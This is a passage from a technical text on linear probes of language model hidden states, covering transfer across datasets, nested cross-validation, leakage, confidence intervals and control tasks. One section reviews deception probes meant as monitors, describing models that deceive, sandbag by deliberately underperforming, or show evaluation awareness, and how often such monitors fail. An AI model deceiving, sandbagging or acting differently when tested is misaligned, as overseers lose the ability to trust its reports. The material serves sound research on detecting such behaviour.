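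This last result shows that one boundary can sort all the datasets, but not that the model represents them in a shared way. Suppose that true and false statements about cities have hidden states (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), and those about arithmetic have (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0). A probe with weights (1, 1, 0) classifies all four correctly, although the two topics use different coordinates. It scores every statement zero on a third topic that uses only the third coordinate. Azizian and colleagues found a similar pattern in real hidden states. Summing the weights of seven separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven datasets, but leaving a dataset out of training lowered performance on it.

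Ying and colleagues also found a better way to compare directions. Their Mahalanobis cosine similarity takes into account Σ, the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data:

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

The Mahalanobis cosine similarity equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test prompts. Suppose the probes' weights are (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the test data has variances of 100 and 0.01 in two uncorrelated coordinates. The ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8, but the Mahalanobis version is 0.998, because the coordinate on which the probes disagree hardly varies. In the reported experiments, the Mahalanobis version explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. This is partly expected, because if a probe trained on the target dataset is accurate, another probe with nearly the same scores must be accurate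 too. The measure also requires that target-trained probe, so it cannot predict transfer to a dataset without labels.

### Deception probes across datasets

Deception probes can score far higher on a random split of their training dataset than on new datasets. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied Gemma 2 9B on ten collections of honest and deceptive replies. Probes trained on 80% of a collection and tested on the rest had an AUROC of at least 0.993 for nine of the ten. The baseline probe was trained instead on examples in which the model repeated simple facts after an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and its AUROC averaged 0.689 across the same ten collections. On one of them, where the model was under pressure to deny facts it knew, its AUROC was 0.374, worse than guessing.

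The researchers then varied the instructions, with versions for 16 types of deception such as bluffing, evasion and concealment. The single probe that did best on a small validation set averaged 0.721. Choosing the best type of instruction for each collection raised the average to 0.797, but that choice relied on the test results. The best probe on one half of a collection was also the best on the other half 45% of the time. That is far above the 6% expected from chance, but too low to treat 0.797 as the accuracy of a working monitor.

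In a larger set of 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts explained 2.5%. The figures for Llama 3.3 70B were 71.0% and 4.5%. This matches Noël's finding for wordings and tasks.

Training data may still contain the necessary information when a probe transfers poorly. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-playing scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its AUROC was 0.706 on reports about insider trading, 0.874 on follow-up questions about the same trades, and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

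The researchers then found the 100 directions along which the role-playing hidden states varied most, and used labels from the target dataset to search for a small subset that would transfer. They still fitted the probe's weights only on role-playing. AUROC rose to 0.93 on the insider trading reports with about 15 directions, and to 0.83 on sandbagging with about 14. Both results were close to those of probes trained on the target datasets. The original probe had therefore combined useful directions with others that did not transfer.

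The choice of directions depended on target labels, so this is not a test on an unfamiliar dataset. In a version without target labels, a language model read examples from the role-playing data and judged which directions seemed general. AUROC was then 0.88 on the insider trading reports but only 0.66 on sandbagging. Good directions existed for both datasets, but finding them without target labels was much harder for sandbagging.

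### What a failed transfer means

A probe can fail on a new dataset because its threshold is misplaced, because it estimates a shared direction poorly, or because the model has no shared representation of the property. Any of these can produce the same low accuracy, so telling them apart requires further measurements.

Comparing accuracy with AUROC reveals a shifted threshold, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A few labelled prompts from the new dataset are enough to adjust the threshold, though the researcher can't then test on them. Marks and Tegmark avoided the problem by subtracting each dataset's average hidden state, which works without labels if the classes are about equally common. If 90% of the new prompts are harmless, the dataset's average lies close to the average of the harmless prompts, and the probe may flag nearly half of them.

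Such shifts matter when probes are used as monitors. When Azizian and colleagues tested probes on a dataset left out of training, the probes accepted 34% of incorrect answers on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. A more cautious way of setting the threshold reduced the average to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of correct answers. Changing the threshold could not fully solve the problem because the probes also ranked the answers badly.

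An AUROC well below 0.5 means the probe has found a real difference but with the wrong sign. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, a decoder trained on a player's own position scored 0.32 when applied to the position of prey that the player was not chasing. The researchers interpret this as a reversed code for left and right. Labels can also cause reversals. In one dataset that Ying and colleagues used, the model was told to play a dishonest person, and true statements were labelled as lies. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements.

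If AUROC is close to 0.5, the next step is to train a second probe on the new dataset, with its own held-out groups. If that probe also fails, the property may not be linearly readable at that layer, or there may be too few prompts to find it. If it succeeds, the researcher can refit the original probe on separate halves of its training groups and compare the two sets of scores on the new dataset. Disagreement between them suggests that the direction was badly estimated, and more prompts or wordings may help. If the scores agree, the estimate is stable, but it may still reflect a confound present in both halves.

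The researcher can then train on several other datasets, still leaving out the new one. If transfer improves, the original probe probably relied on something specific to its dataset. If transfer keeps failing as the training data becomes more varied, separate representations become more likely. The seven-dataset study by Azizian and colleagues provides this kind of evidence, but a probe for mathematical answers had only one other mathematics dataset to train on, and a probe for biology had no other biology dataset.

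## Fitting and scoring the probe without leakage

A held-out prompt is a fair test only if it had no influence on the probe. A prompt can influence the probe without being used in training, for example if a researcher compares 12 layers on the test prompts and reports the best one. This is called leakage, and it usually makes held-out accuracy too high. Researchers can avoid it by making every choice using only the training prompts, then scoring the test prompts once.

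### The procedure in order

For 48 prompts, half with each label, the steps are:

1. Fix the token position before looking at any accuracy. Trying two positions at 12 layers means choosing among 24 candidates.
2. Divide the prompts into six outer folds of eight, with four prompts of each label in every fold. Keep matched pairs and paraphrases together.
3. Set one outer fold aside and divide the other 40 prompts into five inner folds.
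4. For each combination of layer and λ, cross-validate a probe on the five inner folds. Standardise the hidden states each time, using only the four folds in the fit.
5. Take the combination with the best average score, standardise again, and refit the probe on all 40 prompts.
6. Score the eight prompts in the outer fold once.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for the other outer folds and average the six scores.

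This is nested cross-validation. With 12 layers and eight values of λ, it takes 2,886 fits, but each is quick because the ridge solution has only one equation per prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) also uses nested cross-validation to choose among eight penalties from 10⁻⁴ to 10³, with five outer folds and four inner ones.

A researcher with a separate test set needs only the inner loop. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compared all 32 layers by cross-validation on the training data, keeping each pair in the same fold, and then tested the probes on other datasets, so the choice of layer could not inflate the test scores.

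### Standardising with the training prompts

*RAPTOR* standardises coordinate j of a hidden state as

(x_j − μ_j) / s_j

where μ_j and s_j are that coordinate's mean and standard deviation over the training prompts. The test prompts go through the same formula with the same μ_j and s_j. If a coordinate does not vary in the training set, s_j is zero, and *RAPTOR* replaces it with 1. Standardising keeps a few high-variance coordinates from dominating the choice of λ.

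Suppose a coordinate is 1 and 3 in two training prompts and 6 in a test prompt. The training mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the test value standardises to 4. If the researcher includes the test prompt in the mean and standard deviation, it standardises to 1.3 instead, and the training values change too. This leak is often small because it does not involve the labels.

Leaks that involve the labels can greatly inflate held-out accuracy. Suppose the 48 labels are random and the hidden states have 4,096 independent coordinates. If a researcher picks the ten coordinates that correlate best with the labels over all 48 prompts before dividing the prompts into folds, expected held-out accuracy is above 90%, although the true accuracy is 50%. If the researcher instead picks the coordinates separately within each training set, expected held-out accuracy is about 50%.

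### A study with 100 items and 8,192 inputs

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) used nested cross-validation on a small set of 100 prompts. The prompts were requests that went slightly against the values developers usually train into their models, such as asking for help with an unkind message. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered 42 of them with a clarifying question. The probe was trained to predict which ones, using the hidden state at the last token before the reply.

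Each hidden state had 8,192 coordinates, so a perfect training fit would have been little evidence that a probe generalises. Jalal-Kamali fitted logistic probes with a ridge penalty at every fourth layer and scored them with five-fold cross-validation, choosing the penalty strength by a second cross-validation within each training set. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing gives 50% even when one class is larger.

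Balanced accuracy was 63% at layer 0 and 74% at layer 20. It stayed between 83% and 87% from layer 36 to layer 76, peaking at 86.6%. From layer 16 onward, it was higher than in all 200 repetitions with shuffled labels. To check how much the prompts alone revealed, Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model that had not generated any of the replies. That probe reached 72%, about 14 points below the one on the larger model. Jalal-Kamali notes that some of this gap may come from the larger model encoding the same prompts in more detail.

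The inner loop chose the penalty but not the layer, so 86.6% is the best of 20 test scores and is probably a little too high. The 11 layers from 36 to 76 all scored within about four points of one another, which suggests the excess is small. The uncertainty from having only 100 items is larger. If a fixed probe classified 87 of 100 new items correctly, the 95% interval for its accuracy would run from 79% to 93%.

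### What choosing the best layer does

If the labels of 48 test prompts are random, a probe's accuracy averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 7.2 percentage points. If the scores from 12 layers are independent, the highest averages 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, or about 62%. Half the time, at least one layer reaches 62.5% (30 of 48 correct).

Probe accuracies are correlated across layers because each layer adds an update to the hidden state it receives. Neighbouring layers therefore contain much of the same information, and probes fitted on them with the same labels tend to make the same mistakes. If every pair of layers has accuracies with correlation ρ, the best layer's average excess over 50% is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.8, the best of 12 layers averages about 55%. If all the layers gave identical predictions, it would average 50%.

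Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, measured how much a probe's reported accuracy rises when the best layer is chosen using the test fold. They probed 12 layers in each of 16 models on tasks such as identifying a word's last letter, with 800 examples per task. Accuracy was 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points higher than when they chose the layer without the test fold. With 48 prompts, sampling error is about four times larger, so the excess could be several points.

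*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared ordinary with nested cross-validation and reports that selection did not inflate its scores. The ordinary AUROC was 0.005 higher than the nested one for one model and 0.026 lower for another. But ordinary cross-validation fixed the number of dimensions at eight, while nested cross-validation chose it in the inner loop. The comparison therefore does not measure the inflation from reporting the best of several test scores.

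Similar methods can give very different results by chance. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, used brain scans of a person viewing faces and places, and swapped the labels in every other session so that true accuracy should be 50%. He ran almost 50 standard combinations of classifier, feature selection and smoothing. The scores ranged from 44% to 52% with all 12 sessions, but one combination reached 71% with only four sessions.

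Choosing the layer in an inner loop removes the inflation, but the choice may still be mostly noise. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, predicted whether a model's code for 444 programming tasks would pass its tests. In each of 50 random splits, an inner loop chose the penalty and one of eight layers. It chose layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13, layer 33 in 8, and each of the other five at least twice. The eight layers' average AUROCs differed by only 0.005. The nested AUROC of 0.881 is evidence that the hidden states predict correctness, but the study gives little reason to think layer 30 predicts it better than the other layers.

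### Intervals when every answer is correct

A perfect score on a small test set leaves considerable uncertainty about a probe's true accuracy. If a fixed probe has true accuracy θ, the chance that it classifies all 48 independent prompts correctly is θ⁴⁸. This equals 2.5% when θ is 92.6%, which is the lower end of the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval. That interval excludes any accuracy at which the chance of scoring at least as high as observed, or the chance of scoring at least as low, is below 2.5%.

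| Correct test prompts | Exact 95% interval for true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 63.1% to 100% |
| 24 of 24 | 85.8% to 100% |
| 44 of 48 | 80.0% to 97.7% |
| 48 of 48 | 92.6% to 100% |

These intervals apply to a probe tested on new prompts, not to its training accuracy.

The bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty, fails for perfect scores. It repeatedly draws 48 results at random from the 48 observed ones, with replacement, and uses the spread of the resulting accuracies as the interval. If every observed result is correct, every drawn result is too, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The usual normal approximation has the same problem. Its standard error is √(θ̂(1 − θ̂)/N), where θ̂ is the observed accuracy and N is the number of test prompts, so it is zero when θ̂ is 1.

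Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that both methods also perform badly in less extreme cases. In their simulations with 100 test questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval, and consider the exact interval somewhat too wide. For a perfect score on N prompts, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is N/(N + 3.84), which is 92.6% for 48 prompts and 86.2% for 24.

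All of these methods assume independent results. If the 48 prompts form 24 pairs and the probe always gets both prompts in a pair right or both wrong, a perfect score provides only as much evidence as 24 correct out of 24. If the prompts fall into six categories and the probe gets each category entirely right or entirely wrong, the lower limit drops to 54%.

### Why the folds are not independent

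In six-fold cross-validation with 48 prompts, any two training sets of 40 prompts have 32 in common. Each prompt appears in five training sets and one test set, so a single unusual prompt can affect five of the six probes. The six scores are therefore not independent.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?*, simulated datasets with 90 examples and 1,000 features, four of which carried signal. They calculated 90% intervals for the error rate as if the prediction errors were independent. The intervals missed the true error rate 31% of the time instead of the intended 10%, and needed to be about 1.6 times wider to fix this.

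They also showed that cross-validation estimates a fitting method's average error over many training sets better than it estimates the error of the particular model fitted on the actual data, and they proved this for ordinary linear regression. Similarly, a nested score of 85% means that the whole procedure, including the choice of layer and λ, produces probes that average about 85%. The final probe, refitted on all 48 prompts, may do better or worse.

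Repeating cross-validation with new random splits of the same sample does not produce independent results. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, ran their probes on pure noise. When they treated five re-splits of one sample as independent, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% gave false positives 22% to 37% of the time. Even without that mistake, cross-validation made AUROC vary 1.20 to 1.31 times as much as the standard formula predicts, so they now multiply the formula's standard deviation by 1.4. With 24 prompts per class, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.084 before correction. If the same correction holds for a set this small, AUROC has to exceed about 0.69 to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

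The same problem affects Di Cicco's margin of ±0.008, which comes from 50 overlapping splits. For 178 passing and 266 failing tasks, a standard approximation for independent test results gives about ±0.035.

Bates and colleagues proposed another kind of nested cross-validation, which estimates the width of the interval around the error rather than choosing λ or the layer. *Is K-fold cross validation the best model selection method for Machine Learning?* (2024) reports that these intervals contained the true error more often than ordinary ones. But in small samples they varied a lot and tended to be too wide.

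### Leave-one-out from a single fit

Leave-one-out cross-validation on 48 prompts normally means fitting 48 probes, but with ridge regression one fit is enough. The fitted scores are a linear function of the labels, ŷ = Hy, where H is an n-by-n matrix that depends on the hidden states and λ but not on the labels. Its diagonal entry h_i is the leverage of prompt i, which is how much the prompt's own fitted score rises when its label rises by 1.

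Let p_i be the score that prompt i gets from a probe fitted on the other n − 1 prompts. Now replace the label y_i with p_i and refit on all n prompts. The probe stays the same, because it already gives the best fit to the other prompts and has no error on prompt i. Therefore

p_i = (sum of H_ij y_j over all j ≠ i) + h_i p_i

The original fit has y_i in place of p_i on the right:

ŷ_i = (sum of H_ij y_j over all j ≠ i) + h_i y_i

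Subtracting the first equation from the second gives ŷ_i − p_i = h_i(y_i − p_i). Rearranging gives

y_i − p_i = (y_i − ŷ_i) / (1 − h_i)

The leave-one-out error is the training residual divided by one minus the leverage. A weakly penalised probe has residuals close to zero on every prompt, but its leverages are close to 1, so the leave-one-out errors can still be large. The formula also works with an unpenalised intercept. The formula does not repeat the standardisation for each omitted prompt, so standardising with all the prompts causes a small leak.

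### How leave-one-out can score 0%

Leave-one-out is biased when removing a prompt changes the balance of the labels. Suppose n prompts, half with each label, have mutually orthogonal hidden states with the same squared length s. The ridge probe has an unpenalised intercept, and c = s/(s + λ). Because the labels average zero, the probe scores each training prompt c times its label, so training accuracy is 100%. The residual is (1 − c)y_i. The leverage is 1/n + c(1 − 1/n), so one minus the leverage is (1 − c)(1 − 1/n). Dividing the residual by this gives

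y_i − p_i = y_i × n/(n − 1)

and therefore

p_i = −y_i/(n − 1)

Every leave-one-out score has the wrong sign, whatever the values of s and λ, so accuracy is 0%. With 48 prompts, omitting a positive one leaves 23 positive and 24 negative. The omitted prompt is orthogonal to all the others, so its score is just the intercept, which equals the average training label, −1/47. Without an intercept, the score would be zero. The labels could be random, so neither the 100% nor the 0% is evidence of a signal.

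Less extreme data show the same bias. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) reports results for logistic regression trained on random features and labels. Leave-one-out gave an average AUROC of 0.23 instead of the expected 0.5. AUROC was 0 under strong penalties and 0.48 under the weakest, because strongly penalised classifiers give scores close to the average training label. Choosing λ by leave-one-out therefore favours penalties that are too weak.

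Keeping the balance of labels the same in every training set fixes this. Austin and colleagues do so by also dropping a random training example with the opposite label to the one they test. Leaving out a whole matched pair, or using folds with equal numbers of each label, also keeps the balance the same. In the orthogonal example, these methods give every held-out prompt a score of zero, which is correct because the probe has no information about it.

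### What more splits can and cannot repair

Varoquaux also measured how far cross-validated accuracy is from true accuracy. He generated two groups of points that a linear classifier could separate with about 75% accuracy, estimated the classifier's accuracy by cross-validation, and tested it on 10,000 new points. He repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size. The table compares the error margins estimated from the fold scores with the actual margins, which cover the middle 90% of errors. Both are in percentage points.

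| Sample size | Leave-one-out, suggested | Leave-one-out, actual | 50 random splits, suggested | 50 random splits, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±13.8 | ±18.9 | ±3.4 | ±15.3 |
| 100 | ±7.4 | ±10.3 | ±2.0 | ±8.1 |
| 300 | ±4.1 | ±5.9 | ±1.1 | ±4.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.9 | ±0.6 | ±2.1 |

Each of the 50 random splits held out 20% of the sample. Averaging over them made the estimate somewhat more accurate than leave-one-out, because the result depended less on any one division of the data. But the margin of error it suggested was only about a quarter of the actual one. Error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so the actual margins for 48 prompts would be about ±15 points for leave-one-out and ±12 for repeated splits. They would be narrower for a probe whose accuracy is close to 100%.

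Most of this error comes from having few test points. When Varoquaux replaced the trained classifier with the best possible one, which did not depend on the sample, the errors were very similar, and repeated splits no longer had any advantage over leave-one-out. A larger test fold does not help much if the total stays at 48 prompts. Holding out 24 prompts instead of eight makes each fold's score less coarse, but it leaves only 24 for training.

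Adding new prompts reduces the margin of error, but halving it takes about four times as many prompts, 192 instead of 48. The new prompts also need to vary in topic and wording. A researcher who writes them after fixing the layer, λ and weights can also use them to test the final probe directly, without cross-validation.

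## Shuffled labels and other comparisons that give accuracy a meaning

A probe that classifies 31 of 48 held-out prompts correctly has an accuracy of 65%. This could reflect a weak signal or luck, and luck becomes more likely with every layer and penalty the researcher tried. A shuffled-label test measures the accuracy that the same procedure reaches after the labels are randomly shuffled. Other comparisons change the topic, the direction or the model, and each can help rule out a different explanation for a high score.

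### The shuffled-label test

1. Run the whole procedure with the real labels and record the held-out accuracy.
2. Shuffle the labels among the prompts, keeping the same number of each label.
3. Repeat every step that used the labels. This includes making balanced folds, choosing the layer and λ, fitting and scoring.
4. Do this m times, and count the shuffles that score at least as well as the real labels. Call this number b.
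5. Calculate p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

If the labels have no connection with the hidden states, the real labelling is one more random labelling. Ties aside, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 scores, which is why the formula adds 1 to both numbers. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p is 1/201, or about 0.005. Jalal-Kamali's probes reached this limit at every layer from 16 onward. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues, 2017) describes the same test but divides b by m, which gives a p of zero if no shuffle matches the real score. That overstates the evidence, since 200 shuffles cannot show that a result is impossible by chance.

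Step 3 matters most when the researcher has chosen among layers. Suppose the 31 correct answers come from the best of 12 layers. With random labels, a single layer fixed in advance reaches 31 or more about 3% of the time, so shuffling only at the chosen layer would give a p of about 0.03. If the 12 scores are independent, at least one of them reaches 31 or more about 30% of the time, so repeating the choice of layer for each shuffle would give a p of about 0.30. The scores of real layers are correlated, so the correct value lies between these two.

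The test must use held-out accuracy, because a probe that can fit any labelling has 100% training accuracy on every shuffle. Then b equals m and p is 1, however strong the signal is. Rosenblatt and colleagues point out that a biased held-out score doesn't invalidate the test as long as the bias affects the real and shuffled scores in the same way, so the test can still detect a signal when leave-one-out scores are too low.

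### Shuffling pairs and groups

Shuffling labels individually treats the prompts as independent. Suppose the 48 prompts are 24 questions in two wordings each, both wordings of a question have the same label, and the probe always gets both right or both wrong. If it is right on 16 questions, its accuracy is 67%. Shuffling the 48 labels individually gives a p-value of about 0.015. Shuffling the labels by question, so that both wordings keep the same label, gives about 0.076. The second value is correct because there are only 24 independent results.

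With matched pairs, free shuffling usually errs in the other direction. Suppose the two prompts in a pair have almost identical hidden states that contain nothing about the property. The probe gives both the same label, and since their real labels are opposite, it gets exactly one right, so accuracy is always close to 50%. Free shuffling gives both prompts the same label in about half the pairs. The probe gets both right or both wrong in those pairs, and accuracy varies with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. A genuine score of 58% could then look like chance. The researcher should instead toss a coin for each pair and swap its two labels on heads.

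Swapping labels within pairs also keeps every fold balanced, so the same folds work for all the shuffles. For a given set of folds, layer and λ, the held-out ridge scores are a fixed linear function of the labels. One matrix can therefore produce the scores for every shuffle, so running thousands of shuffles takes little compute.

With few groups, the test cannot produce a small p-value. If all the harmful prompts come from three datasets and all the harmless ones from three others, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels to datasets. The real assignment and its reverse give the same accuracy, so p cannot fall below 2/20, or 0.10, however many prompts each dataset contains.

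*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses shuffled labels to test whether probes transfer better between tasks of the same type. The researchers trained a probe on each of 25 reasoning tasks and tested it on the other 24, which gave 600 results. In Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC averaged 0.71 between tasks of the same type, such as two arithmetic tasks, and 0.65 between tasks of different types. Results that share a task are not independent, and each task contributes to 48 results, so the researchers shuffled the types among the tasks rather than among the results. None of 100,000 shuffles produced as large a gap, which gives a p-value of about 0.00001.

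### What a small p means

*Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman, 2016) describes comparing accuracy with chance as an indirect two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of points come from the same distribution. A small p is therefore evidence that the hidden states of the two prompt sets differ. It does not identify the difference, and a confound such as punctuation is enough to produce a small p. The p-value also does not measure how useful the probe is. If a fixed probe labels 550 of 1,000 new prompts correctly, p is below 0.001, but the probe is wrong on 45% of them.

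A large p-value from 48 prompts is weak evidence that the sets are the same. Accuracy on 48 prompts can take only 49 values, and every shuffle that ties with the real labels raises the p-value. In simulations by Rosenblatt and colleagues with 40 points in 23 dimensions, tests that directly compared the group averages detected differences more often than tests based on accuracy. The formulas of Ramdas and colleagues imply that, when the difference is weak and the covariance matrix is known, a classifier fitted on half the points and tested on the other half needs about 2.5 times as many points as the best possible test. A researcher who only wants to know whether two prompt sets differ can shuffle the labels and use the distance between the group averages as the score.

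### Control tasks and selectivity

Using random labels to judge probes of language models goes back to Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 parts of speech. They also created a control task in which every distinct word gets a random part of speech and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn this task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

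| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on the real task but differ greatly in how much they can memorise. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's first two layers differently. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second, where words were harder to memorise.

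Accuracy on the control task is far above chance because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences. In a set of 48 unrelated prompts, nothing recurs, so the control task amounts to shuffling the labels, and selectivity is held-out accuracy minus about 50 points. If the prompts share templates, a researcher can instead give each template a random label. A high score on that control would mean that the probe can succeed on that split by recognising templates.

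Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the reasoning behind selectivity. They define what a representation encodes as the information it carries about a property, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however much it can memorise. By the same definition, hidden states cannot contain more information about a property than the sentence they come from. Pimentel and colleagues therefore compare each word's hidden state with a vector that depends on the word alone, which resembles a text-only baseline. For parts of speech, the hidden states of the language model BERT gave a higher estimate than this baseline in only five of eleven languages. Their argument about information is convincing, but most probe studies are meant to measure how easily a simple classifier can use that information. Pimentel and colleagues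 acknowledge that this ease of use still needs a formal definition.

Accuracy on a control task depends on the model as well as on the probe's ability to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy dropped substantially when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one. The probing methods stayed the same, so the score must depend on how clearly the hidden states identify each word. Selectivity can therefore be low because a model represents words well.

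*Model Internal Sleuthing* used ridge probes on 25 models. In early layers, the probes identified a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", with 80–100% accuracy, but selectivity was close to zero. For grammatical features such as tense and number, selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6. The paper attributes the high accuracy on dictionary forms mostly to surface correlations. But recognising the written word is nearly enough to solve both the real task and the control, so low selectivity is expected even if the model represents word identity clearly.

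The method is still standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. High selectivity is evidence against memorisation of repeated items, but a confound present in the real task and absent from the control also raises selectivity.

### One label per position

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* adapted control tasks to a case where the repeated item is a position in a text. The researchers had a model reason step by step, then copied the hidden state of each reasoning token into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled a hidden state "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" otherwise. In Llama 3.1 8B, 17% of the hidden states were recovering, and probes predicted the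 label on new questions with an average AUROC of 0.836.

Earlier positions recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by estimating how far into the reasoning a token is. The researchers tested this with two controls:

| Control | What happens to the labels | AUROC of control probe, Llama / Qwen | Selectivity, Llama / Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | All hidden states at a position share one random label | 0.615 / 0.599 | 0.221 / 0.197 |
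| Within-position | The real labels are shuffled among hidden states at the same position | 0.552 / 0.532 | 0.284 / 0.263 |

The origin control measures how well a probe can recognise positions and memorise arbitrary labels for them. Within-position shuffling keeps each position's real success rate, so it measures how much that rate alone can contribute. Shuffling tests the confound more directly, and its AUROC of 0.552 means that position explains only a small part of the probe's 0.836. Selectivity against the shuffled control was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model.

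Within-position shuffling also randomises which questions recover at a given position, so a probe that recognises easy questions would beat the control without detecting anything about the progress of the reasoning. Shuffling within both position and question is not possible, because each question has only one hidden state per position and layer. The control probes also reused the penalty chosen for the real labels. Tuning it to the control labels might have raised the control AUROC and lowered the selectivity slightly.

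### An unrelated topic

Nearly any two topics differ in vocabulary, and a language model's hidden states reflect this. A held-out accuracy of 98% on political prompts may therefore not be unusual. An unrelated-topic control repeats the procedure on a contrast of no special interest, such as food against technology. This tests whether an ordinary change of topic gives equally high accuracy.

The comparison is fair only if the two contrasts have the same number of prompts and the same balance of labels, and preferably similar lengths and numbers of wordings. In the isotropic model with d = 4,096 and s = 2, expected accuracy is 66% with 48 prompts and 87% with 480. A control with 480 prompts would therefore be expected to score 21 points higher than a contrast with 48, even if its groups were no further apart. The researcher must also choose the layer separately for each contrast by the same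 rule, and score both on held-out prompts, because a weakly penalised ridge probe will usually fit either training set perfectly.

If the main contrast scores higher than an unrelated one on held-out prompts, the property may be especially clear in the hidden states, or the main prompts may contain a stronger confound. If the scores are equal, the model may still represent the property, but accuracy gives no reason to consider it special. Small differences mean little with 48 prompts. Even if the probes are fixed and the results are independent, 48 correct against 45 gives a two-sided p of 0.24 by Fisher's exact test. Several unrelated contrasts are better than one, since a single contrast may be unusually easy.

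In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) used both a second contrast and random labels in a study of nine vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They probed the last text token's hidden state to distinguish real images from black ones, with 1,000 examples of each. Accuracy at the best layer was at least 99% for every model. The result was the same when random noise replaced the black images, so high accuracy did not depend on the images being black.

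For three of the models, Hong and Quan also assigned random labels to the 1,000 hidden states from real images. Average accuracy across layers was between 47.8% and 48.6%, and no layer exceeded 53%. They used one random assignment, so this is a check on the procedure rather than a full permutation test. A random split of the real images produces two samples from the same distribution, so the check does not answer the objection that any two distributions of inputs might be separable, although Hong and Quan argue that it does. Testing that objection would require two kinds of ordinary image, such as indoor and outdoor scenes.

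Hong and Quan conclude only that the hidden states reflect whether the image is missing. The probes were nearly perfect for every model, but when asked about a black image, different models invented an answer anywhere from 1.1% to 99.4% of the time.

### A random direction

A random-direction control replaces the probe's weight vector with a random one and scores the same test prompts. Heidari and colleagues used it to check the evaluation direction they built from 16 pairs of prompts. They drew random directions with ten seeds at each layer of six models. The random directions' AUROC stayed near 0.5 at every layer, while the fitted direction's exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of each model. They conclude that the separation is specific to evaluation awareness.

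The control supports only the less specific conclusion that not just any direction will separate the two groups. In thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to whatever separates them, even if they differ only in punctuation. In the isotropic model with d = 4,096 and s = 5, a probe fitted on 48 prompts is 99% accurate, while a random direction typically has an AUROC within about 0.04 of 0.5. Averaging over seeds brings the random-direction AUROC even closer to 0.5, because the AUROCs of a direction and its opposite add up to 1.

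Refitting on shuffled labels is a harder comparison. For each of the 16 pairs, a researcher would toss a coin and swap the labels on heads, then recompute the direction and score the same test prompts, choosing the best layer each time. These directions come from real hidden states, so they tend to follow the directions in which the states vary most and can separate the test groups by accident. If the original direction beats nearly all the shuffled-label directions, its success depends on how the pairs were labelled. Beating random directions would not show this, because they are not fitted to any data.

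Neither comparison removes confounds. For Nemotron3-49B, the last-token AUROC exceeded 0.7 only in the earliest layers, where the hidden state still depends mostly on the last token itself. A difference in how the real conversations and the benchmark questions end could explain that result.

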